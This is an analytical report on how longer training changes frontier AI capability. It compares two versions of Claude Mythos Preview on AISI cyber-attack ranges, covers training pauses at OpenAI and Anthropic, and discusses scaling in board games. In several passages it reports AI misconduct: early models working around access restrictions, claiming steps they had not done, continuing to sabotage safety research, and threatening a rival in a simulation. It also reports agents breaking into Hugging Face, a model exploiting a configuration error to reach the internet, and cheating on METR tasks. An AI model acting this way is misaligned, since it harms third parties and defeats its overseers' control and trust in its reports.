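DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides the most relevant open evidence, because it was a very large model, close to the frontier in early 2025. It shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's single-attempt performance with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. But developers have since put much more compute into this stage. Khatri and colleagues cite more than a tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 alone. The gains from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run may therefore not match those from a similar share of a newer run.

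The general form of the S-shaped law probably applies to larger models, since it fit both an 8-billion-parameter model and Scout. Its constants cannot be reused, because they changed with the model, the answer length and other parts of the recipe. Frontier developers also train agents on long tasks with tools, which Khatri and colleagues left for future work.

EvoLM's turning points are a poor guide to when a frontier model would stop improving. They come from a very small model that trained on the same problems up to 32 times, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its problems only 1.6 times. Cheng and colleagues used larger models, but their main runs produced about 1.6 million answers, less than a third of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total. Khatri and colleagues' longest runs were several times larger than ProRL's, but the team measured average pass rates and did not test whether the models could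 solve new problems when given many attempts.

An agent's errors compound over the steps of a task, as they do over the tokens of an answer. On a 20-step task, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 12% to 82%. Longer reinforcement learning could therefore make an agent far more capable at long tasks just by making it more reliable, even if it never learned a new way to carry out any single step. Tests of an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview give more direct evidence of how much a frontier model changes between versions.

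## What do two versions of the same frontier model show?

The best public example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Outside testers tried an early version before Anthropic released the model in April 2026, then tried the released version. The released version was better at breaking into computer systems, probably by a wide margin. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much training separated the two versions, or what kind, so longer training may not explain all of the gain.

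### Two versions on the same tests

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave access only to a group of organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had already received an early version. It tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent carries out an attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial site.

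AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint and for GPT-5.5, a competing model from OpenAI. The zeros in the table come from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

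| Attempts finished | Early Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newer checkpoint was the version that Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI dates that version to 7 April, so Anthropic had not trained it in the month between the two reports. The table therefore compares a pre-release snapshot with the released model.

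Both ranges are easier to attack than most real networks because nobody defends them and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are therefore limited evidence about real attacks, but this matters less when comparing two versions tested on the same ranges.

### Could the difference be chance?

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for a model that finishes 3 of 10, and 26% to 88% for one that finishes 6 of 10.

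Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. Suppose that the versions were equally good and that 9 of the 20 attempts on The Last Ones were going to succeed anyway. The chance that exactly k of those successes fall to the early version is

C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9).

Adding this up for k from 0 to 3 gives 0.185. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the probability that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much is 0.37.

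The same test gives 0.21 on the second range, Cooling Tower, which is only slightly stronger evidence. If the early version had a 15% chance of finishing in each attempt, it would fail all ten about one time in five. Testing the two ranges together lowers the probability to 0.07, which is suggestive but above the conventional 0.05 threshold. AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to reliably distinguish a true completion rate of 30% from one of 60%.

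Even if the success rate on The Last Ones really doubled, the newer version isn't necessarily twice as skilled, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over 32 steps.

The Cooling Tower results are also important because the newer version completed the attack three times, proving that it can do a task no model had done before. The early version's ten failures show that it would seldom have succeeded, although they don't prove that it couldn't.

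### A wider set of cyber tests

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, the Cyber-ECI. It is a version of the group's general capabilities index, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on one scale. This lets readers compare two models even if they took partly different tests, though the estimate is less certain when the models share few tests.

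Epoch AI then compared each model with the trend in scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about as well as the trend would predict for a model released 7 months later (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months), and the early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5.

As a rough estimate, the two versions of Mythos Preview were therefore about four months of ordinary progress apart. This is the difference between 7 and 3, and it assumes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came out at about the same time. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

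The index is better evidence than 20 attempts on two ranges, but the two versions did not take all the same tests. The comparison therefore depends on how accurately the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty. For example, Epoch AI's notes describe a result for the early version on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for cyber defence, and one for the April version on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in a browser component.

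The index also partly depends on AISI's results. Much of the April version's lead comes from large gains on four sets of tests, including AISI's ranges. However, the index excludes the three completed runs of Cooling Tower because AISI did not publish the average number of steps that Epoch AI needed.

The seven-month figure also applies mainly to exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Organisations reported many more serious flaws after the release, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

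### How one name for two models misled people

Some critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the critics had a point, but that some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview. That version was close to GPT-5.5, and each model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who took those scores to describe the April release would have concluded that Anthropic had no lead.

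Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved all 35 problems from a benchmark called Cybench in each of ten trials, so a better model could not have scored higher.

AISI had the same difficulty with its collection of shorter tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, even under a tight token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the limit. The gap showed only when harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out.

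Cost also complicates the comparison. The Decoder reports that XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, concluded that an agent running on GPT-5.5 could often match or beat Mythos Preview for less money if given more time. Two models that perform equally well on the same budget can therefore differ widely when given the same number of attempts.

The same care applies to METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete. The update log for METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" under 8 May 2026, so the estimate describes an early version rather than the April release.

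On the same day, METR added a warning that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If both versions have horizons longer than that, repeating the test on the April release would not have shown how much their horizons differ.

The choice of version matters less for METR's long-term trend, because one model moves it only slightly. AISI calculates that METR's figures imply the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it. But someone using METR's figure to judge the released model could be badly wrong.

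### What Anthropic has said about the training in between

Anthropic has disclosed little about what happened between the two versions, and gives no number of training steps, tokens or operations. According to its system card, it takes snapshots at various points in training, and its own results come from the final one unless noted otherwise. It made the first early version available to staff on 24 February 2026 and released the model 42 days later. If AISI's early snapshot was no older than the one staff received, the two versions were at most six weeks apart, and training may have taken up only part of that time.

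Most of the extra training was probably post-training, though the report on this model does not settle the matter. The early version could already plan and carry out long tasks with tools, which a model normally learns after pretraining, and Anthropic writes that it tested versions continuously throughout post-training. A pretraining snapshot performs much worse if its learning rate has not yet come down, but this is unlikely to explain the difference if the extra training was mostly post-training.

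The two versions differ in how they were trained as well as for how long. Staff using early versions saw them take reckless actions, such as working around access restrictions to finish a task. In response, Anthropic changed how it trained the model at several points. It writes that the versions behind the worst incidents came before some of its most effective training measures.

Some of those changes could have improved the cyber results without adding knowledge of cybersecurity. Users of earlier versions reported that the model sometimes responded to inputs that did not exist. It could also put too much effort into documenting its progress when it was running out of room for text. The first snapshot tested for internal use tended to claim it had completed steps that it had not. Anthropic reports that the first two problems had largely improved by the final version. Any of the three could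 ruin an attack that takes dozens of steps, so correcting them might account for part of the gain. No published test distinguishes this explanation from an increase in skill.

Outsiders are unlikely to learn much more from the available documents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether the model might act harmfully on its own. The company withheld some passages, including part of a discussion comparing the development of Mythos Preview with that of earlier models, because they would reveal commercially sensitive information or make misuse easier.

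### Why an early test can understate the released model

METR writes that an evaluation normally takes it at least one to two weeks, and that unreleased models require extra work, such as setting up secure access. Outside testers who want to report before a release therefore often have to start testing a snapshot of the model while the developer is still training it.

Tests of an early snapshot can understate what the released model can do, as happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card summarized outside cyber tests of an early snapshot. The summary doesn't name the testers, but it closely matches AISI's results. The snapshot finished a simulated attack on a company but failed on an industrial range, and Anthropic treated that failure as a limit on how large the model's improvement could be. AISI later found that the version released the same day as the system card could finish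 the industrial range.

Anthropic warned that the results were a lower bound, because the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit. The snapshot's age was a second reason to expect the results to be too low.

An outside test of AI research ability had similar limits. The early snapshot rediscovered four of the five main ideas behind an unpublished piece of machine learning work, while Opus 4.6 found two. The snapshot missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time and partly because it tested its ideas too little and was too confident in its conclusions. This result cannot show whether the released version would have done better.

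An early test can be wrong in the other direction, by overstating how often a later version will behave badly. Outside testers checked whether two unreleased checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would continue undermining safety research when given records of work in which an AI agent had already begun to do so. The earlier checkpoint continued in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

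Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, also had access to only an earlier version of the model. That version competed more aggressively than older Claude models, and in one case threatened to cut off a rival's supplies to control its prices. Anthropic said it expected the final model to behave at least somewhat better and regretted not giving Andon Labs access to it.

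Early tests are still worth running, because AISI's first results showed in time for the announcement that Mythos Preview could do something no earlier model had done. But a developer that wants outside results to apply to its product has to let testers repeat the most important tests on the final version, and everyone who publishes a score needs to state which version was tested.

Model names are a poor substitute for that information. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. The two versions of Mythos Preview may have differed by more than that, even though they shared a name.

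## What does a pause or a later start cost?

A pause delays a training run but loses almost none of what the model has learned, because the developer can save the model and continue from the same point. A later start also delays the run, though the run may then benefit from better chips and methods. If the release date stays fixed, either one leaves less time for training and can lead to a weaker model. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, but neither has published an estimate of the capability it gave up.

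### Interrupting a run is not the same as ending it

Pausing a training run only delays the gains from the remaining training, while ending the run early loses them. To resume properly, the developer needs the model's parameters, the optimizer's record of recent corrections, and the run's position in the training text and the learning-rate schedule. The next training step is then essentially the same as it would have been without the pause.

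Developers routinely pause and restart training because hardware fails. When Meta trained its OPT models, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two at a time. The K2 Team saved checkpoints so often that an unexpected stop could lose at most about 0.06% of the work from its largest model's first training stage. Restarts carry some risk, as the numerical error in one of the Cerebras runs showed.

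OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a limit on loss, which would also interrupt training without undoing it. A developer could keep the checkpoint and resume training once the limit was lifted.

### Resuming after the learning rate has come down

A finished model is harder to continue training than a checkpoint saved while the learning rate was still constant, especially if the finished model spent a long time at low learning rates. A developer who expects to train a model further should therefore keep the last checkpoint from before the rate began to fall, as well as the finished model.

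The developer may also want to continue training with a larger model. In *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enlarged mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained for a long time. One method puts a copy of each layer next to the original, which doubles the depth. Another duplicates the experts and adds a little random noise so that the copies can learn different things. Copying layers gave better results after further training, but duplicating experts disturbed the model less at first.

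To find out how much the earlier training helped, the researchers took checkpoints from a 3-billion-parameter model, doubled each to 6 billion parameters by copying layers, and trained every enlarged model with the same amount of additional compute. The first row shows a 6-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Scores are average accuracy on several tests, in per cent.

| Earlier training steps | Before the additional training | After it |
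|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.59 | 38.79 |
| 8,000 | 35.67 | 42.07 |
| 40,000 | 41.11 | 47.00 |
| 72,000 | 43.66 | 47.90 |
| 88,000 | 46.43 | 48.99 |
| 96,000 | 46.19 | 48.52 |

Training for longer before the restart generally gave a better final model, but the benefit shrank once the small model's learning rate began to fall at about 72,000 steps. The checkpoint at 88,000 steps started 2.8 points ahead of the one at 72,000 and finished 1.1 points ahead. Wang and colleagues think this may be because they restarted every model at the same constant learning rate, which may not suit a model whose rate was already falling. They recommend either tuning the rate or starting from a checkpoint taken before it begins to fall.

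The largest experiment enlarged a 17-billion-parameter model to 70 billion parameters, using a dataset of one trillion tokens. The reported gain in accuracy was 10.66% over a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the small model, which is reasonable for a developer who already has the checkpoint. When all the compute was counted in the smaller experiment, the advantage was modest. The model trained from scratch scored 45.03%, and one enlarged after 32,000 steps scored 48.15%. One enlarged after 64,000 steps scored 46.12%, because it had less compute left for training at the larger size.

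### Why a later start can be better

A developer who waits to start a run can buy better chips and use better methods, but has less time to train before a fixed deadline. Epoch AI used this trade-off in 2022 to estimate the longest run worth doing.

Suppose the deadline is at time T and the developer starts at time s with a fixed budget, buying all the chips at the start. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the total compute is

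C(s) = C₀ × e^(gs) × (T − s),

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the budget. The exponential is the speed of the chips, and T − s is how long they run. To find the best start, take the derivative:

dC/ds = C₀ × e^(gs) × (g(T − s) − 1).

Waiting increases the total as long as more than 1/g years remain before the deadline, and reduces it after that. The best run therefore lasts exactly 1/g years. A later deadline delays the best run without making it longer.

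The result depends heavily on g. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, which gives g = ln 1.35 = 0.30 and a best length of 3.3 years, or 40 months. Epoch AI also estimates that improvements in training methods triple the effect of each operation every year. Including them adds ln 3 = 1.10, which raises g to 1.40 and cuts the best length to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. C then stands for effective compute, where switching to a method that needs a third as many operations for the same result counts as tripling the compute.

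Missing the best length by a moderate amount costs fairly little. A run of length L gets

gL × e^(1 − gL)

of the greatest possible effective compute. At half the best length this is 82%, and at twice the best length it is 74%. With g at 1.40, a three-month run still gets 67%.

### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI compared this limit with the training times of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at the time. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, frontier runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. Both figures are uncertain, with intervals of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date. The central figures imply a typical frontier run of about six months in May 2026.

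Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That growth could slow when runs stop getting longer, though developers could make up for it by using more chips at once.

The argument describes what developers do less well. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique from a mentorship programme that Epoch AI's researchers took part in, tested it on 95 past runs. If developers timed their runs to get the most compute for their money, they would tend to use recent chips, and shorter runs would tend to use better ones. But the average run used a chip 2.5 years old, which roughly doubled the cost of the same computation. Run length and chip quality were unrelated in almost every year.

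People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the researchers that developers can't plan around hardware and software progress because it is too hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI changed chips partway through training GPT-4 and that this lengthened the run. The critique gives a more than 95% chance that the model fails to describe past decisions.

Two of its objections also apply to the calculation. New chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who waits a few months usually gets the same ones. A developer can also use or rent out the chips after a run, so buying many of them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the formula assumes.

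The first objection changes the limit only modestly, because most of the fast rate comes from better methods. Without any improvement in hardware, the best length is 1/1.10 years, or 10.9 months, instead of 8.6. The larger uncertainty is how quickly methods improve and whether developers can adopt new ones during a run, which would give them less reason to wait.

The longer limits are plausible, according to the critique. The longest training run in its data took six months, which ruled out only the strictest limit, 5.4 months. That limit also assumed growing budgets, which Epoch AI has since left out of its calculation because developers can add newly bought chips during a run.

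By the same reasoning, after a long enough pause, starting a new run is better than finishing the old one. Suppose a developer stops halfway through a run, and the methods discovered during the pause work only in a new run. A new run would have only half the training time of the full old run, so its methods would have to be twice as efficient to match it. If methods triple in efficiency each year, that takes about 7.6 months (0.5 × 3^0.63 = 1). After a two-week pause, continuing from the old checkpoint is still far better than starting over. Over longer periods, better methods can greatly reduce the training needed. OpenAI kept changing the design of an agent that played the video game Dota 2 during a long run, then retrained it from scratch with the final design using only about 20% as much training.

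### OpenAI's two interruptions

OpenAI first interrupted training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The announcement doesn't date the pause, but it probably began in late July. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a sharp fall in reinforcement learning after 20 July, when the company shut down the service that runs code during training.

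OpenAI delayed some work for much longer. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of its Astra model, while it set stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

A pause that covers only one model may mostly redirect research to other models. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. These figures cover the restrictions on Astra, not the two-week pause,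 when total use fell sharply.

The second interruption began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days later, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

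OpenAI resumed training under different conditions. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company decided to train its frontier models without internet access and let them practise on stored copies of web pages. A resumed run can therefore differ from the interrupted one, even if it starts from the same checkpoint. Nobody has published a test of whether models trained this way are worse at using the live web.

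### Anthropic's later start

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times). He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic would wait longer, he said, if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

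Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, but argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The wait does not interrupt training, but researchers lose two weeks of whatever extra help the new model would have given compared with the one they already had. The size of that loss depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

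### Estimates of the cost in capability

OpenAI wrote that its security changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for money or capability. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the attack. That estimate does not include the cost of the pause.

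If a developer moves the release back by as long as the pause lasted, the model can still get all its planned training. If the release date stays fixed, the cost depends on how far training had got. Take a reinforcement learning run planned for ten weeks that loses two of them, or 20% of its compute. The S-shaped law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their longest run gives these estimates:

| Planned compute | Share of possible gain after ten weeks | After eight weeks |
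|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 46% | 37% |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | 93% | 90% |

The shorter run loses three times as much improvement from the same two weeks, because it would have ended while the model was still improving quickly. These constants come from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, so they illustrate the pattern but do not measure what OpenAI lost.

The estimated effect on pretraining is small. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model was due to train on 1.4 trillion tokens over 90 days but missed 14 of those days. The Chinchilla law, with the replication's constants, predicts a final loss only about 0.005 higher. Halving the training would raise the loss by 0.022.

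Anthropic's six-week delay could make its next model better or worse. If it had planned a six-month run and methods keep tripling in efficiency each year, training for the full six months and releasing the model later would give the run about 13% more effective compute than planned. Keeping the original end date would give it about 13% less, because the lost training time would outweigh the better methods. Anthropic has not published the planned length of the run, and moving staff to security work may have slowed its search for better methods.

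The new safeguards also require extra compute and, unlike the pause, they do so in every run. Inference compute is what a model uses to produce its answers and actions, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If a reinforcement learning run would spend ten weeks on monitored inference, the same chips would need about two more weeks, which is as long as the pause.

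## How much more powerful is the system that was trained longer?

In board games, a program with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two games in three. The opponent can often make up the difference by computing for longer before each move, and the advantage fades if both programs keep training. But on long tasks, a slightly more reliable system may be twice as likely to finish. What either system could achieve in the world also depends on the resources and access people give it.

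### Three days of AlphaGo Zero

Benchmarks score two systems separately, but in a board game they can play each other. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Given a board position, its neural network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search program uses these predictions to explore likely continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's winner, which improves later searches.

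The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program greedily captured stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. Within 24 hours, it beat a network of the same design that had learned from human games. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the earlier DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At 72 hours, it played AlphaGo Lee under match conditions and won 100 games to 0.

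AlphaGo Lee had a different design from AlphaGo Zero, but its strength was fixed, so it can be used to measure AlphaGo Zero's progress. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's training from 36 to 72 hours took it from roughly AlphaGo Lee's level to beating AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Researchers measure such gaps in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A score of 100–0 implies, with 95% confidence, a win rate of at least 97%, which corresponds to a lead of at least about 600 points.

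The comparison is rough because the rating at 36 hours came from games with 0.4 seconds per move, while the match used two-hour time controls. DeepMind also lowered the learning rate during the run, so the 36-hour copy may have been weaker than a system from a run planned to end at 36 hours.

Later checkpoints weren't always stronger. Every 1,000 steps, a new checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far, and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it. The program also learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human players learn early, unexpectedly late in its training.

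DeepMind then trained another AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days. The World Economic Forum (2017) gives ratings of more than 4,000 for the three-day version and almost 5,200 for the 40-day version. The gap cannot all be credited to longer training, because DeepMind had also retuned the search settings and the 40-day network had 40 blocks of layers instead of 20. Its final rating also came from games with 5 seconds per move.

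### How often does more training win?

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the effect of training compute more systematically. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. He saved 2,800 snapshots and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing.

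Each network started at random play, improved quickly and then levelled off. Jones took the best rating any network achieved for each amount of compute. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points, and twice as much was enough to win about two thirds of games.

A toy model gives the same result. Suppose each player draws one random number for every unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with r times as much compute as its opponent then wins with probability

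r / (r + 1).

In the toy model, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time, and a player with ten times the compute wins 91% of the time. The fitted slope of 500 points implies slightly higher win rates of 70% and 95%. Jones suggests that a Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but he says the match with the toy model may be a coincidence.

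The two-thirds rule does not apply directly to one network trained for twice as long, because compute in these experiments also depended on the network's size. A single network can gain more than the rule predicts early in its run and almost nothing once its performance levels off. Extra training also gives no advantage once both players are perfect, which happens soon on a small board. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the longer-trained program can gain a larger advantage in a harder game.

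*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago similar to that in Hex. These games all have exact rules and a clear winner, but most work that people give to language models has neither.

### Thinking time in place of training

Jones also varied how many positions the program searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. At that rate, a program with half the training compute needs about 2.3 times as much search. Jones was surprised that the two were so interchangeable, since search seems to take much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

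AlphaGo Zero also relied heavily on search. The 40-day version was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055. AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739 with search, would beat that network in about 98% of games. Search during play can therefore make up for a very large difference in training.

Language models can use more computation on a question by trying it several times. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts needs 14 tries to match a single try by one that solves it half the time. On a very hard problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 100 tries to match a single try by one that succeeds once in 100.

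*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds a fourth term, G/kᶜ, to the Chinchilla law, where k is the number of attempts and G and c are new constants. The loss in this version measures how unlikely the model is to get at least one attempt right. More attempts shrink only the fourth term. Under this law, a model can match a longer-trained model of the same size by making more attempts only if the gap between their training terms is smaller than the longer-trained model's fourth term. Otherwise, no number of attempts is enough. The researchers fitted the law to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters on fairly simple tasks, so it can't be used to calculate how many extra attempts would make up for less training in a frontier model.

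Extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A program can check code by running tests, but an essay or a research plan is harder to check. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a scorer chooses among several answers. In that model, extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

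A model can also do more computation for each token. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tests models that run some of their layers more than once, which raises the training computation per token by 16% to 25%, depending on how one counts. After 5 billion tokens of continued training, a looped model with 0.8 billion parameters was as good as an ordinary copy trained on 18% more tokens. Looping therefore improved the model about as much as spending the same computation on more tokens would have, but the looped model also needs more computation every time someone uses it.

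Some systems train on a question before answering it. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) studied two small puzzle-solving models that are not language models, varying the amount of pretraining and the amount of training on each new puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

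Giving the models 20 times as much training on each puzzle improved the score in every comparison, typically by five or six percentage points. Roughly tripling the pretraining helped one model in all eight comparisons but the other in only four. Without pretraining, the first model's best score fell from 37.5% of puzzles solved to 19.6%, while the second's fell from 40.0% to 35.5%. How well training on each puzzle can replace pretraining therefore depends heavily on the model's design, although each result comes from a single run.

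Training on every puzzle also takes a lot of compute. For the larger model, the bigger budget took about half a GPU-hour per puzzle, more than ten times as much as the smaller budget. A developer can pretrain a model once and use the result on every later question, but has to run the extra thinking again each time.

### Small gains on long tasks

An agent's errors compound over a long task. If it gets each of n independent steps right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing is pⁿ.

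| Steps | Success at 96% per step | Success at 98% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 8 | 72% | 85% | 1.2 |
| 32 | 27% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 13% | 7.9 |

An increase in reliability from 96% to 98% is barely noticeable on a single step, but it almost doubles the chance of finishing a 32-step task. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview differed by about as much on AISI's 32-step attack, although ten attempts each were too few to measure the gap well. Halving the error rate in this way also doubles the length of task that a system finishes half the time, from about 17 steps to 34.

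Real agents don't fit this formula exactly, because they can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 4% of steps but corrects half of those errors in time does as well as one that makes errors on 2% and corrects none. More training could therefore help with long tasks by teaching a model to check its work, even if it makes just as many mistakes. The formula can also be too optimistic, because an early mistake can make every later step harder, and a single step that the model cannot do will stop it however reliable it is on the others.

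METR's time horizons provide a rough test of whether an agent's errors are independent. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the length of task the agent completed half the time would be 3.1 times the length it completed 80% of the time. The measured ratios are much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours and 1.5 hours, a ratio of 8.

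Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. One reason may be that models repair some of their mistakes. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, so a model may complete some long ones easily and fail some short ones every time. Cheating also inflates the longer horizon. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

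These figures suggest a smaller gain than the table does. Going from 50% to 80% success quadruples the odds, from 1:1 to 4:1. If that requires tasks one-eighth as long, which is three halvings, each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A model that can handle tasks twice as long would then still make a useful gain on the same task, but from 27% to about 37% instead of 52%.

### Why a fixed head start matters less over time

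Suppose two copies of the same model train at the same speed, and one starts a month earlier. When the later copy has trained for a month, the earlier one has had twice as much training. When the later copy has trained for a year, the earlier one has had only a twelfth more.

The table applies this to a 70-billion-parameter model that trains on 700 billion tokens a month. The loss gap comes from the Chinchilla law with the replication's constants. For comparison, the last column gives the win rate in Jones's toy model for two players whose compute differs by the same ratio.

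| Training of the later copy | Extra training of the earlier copy | Gap in loss | Win rate at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 0.022 | 67% |
| 3 months | 33% | 0.006 | 57% |
| 6 months | 17% | 0.003 | 54% |
| 12 months | 8% | 0.001 | 52% |

The lead in time never shrinks, because the later copy always needs another month to reach the earlier copy's current level. But a month of training improves the model less and less. At any moment,

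gap in ability ≈ head start × current speed of improvement.

A model's lead over one trained for less time shrinks during a single training run because improvement slows, but the lead may not shrink between developers who keep building better models. AISI calculates that the length of the tasks frontier models can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a developer one month ahead always has models that can handle tasks about 19% longer than its rival's models can.

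### Can a lead grow?

A lead in ability grows if improvement speeds up, and a strong AI system might speed it up by helping its developer build better systems. If this process could continue without people, the system would be capable of what researchers call recursive self-improvement.

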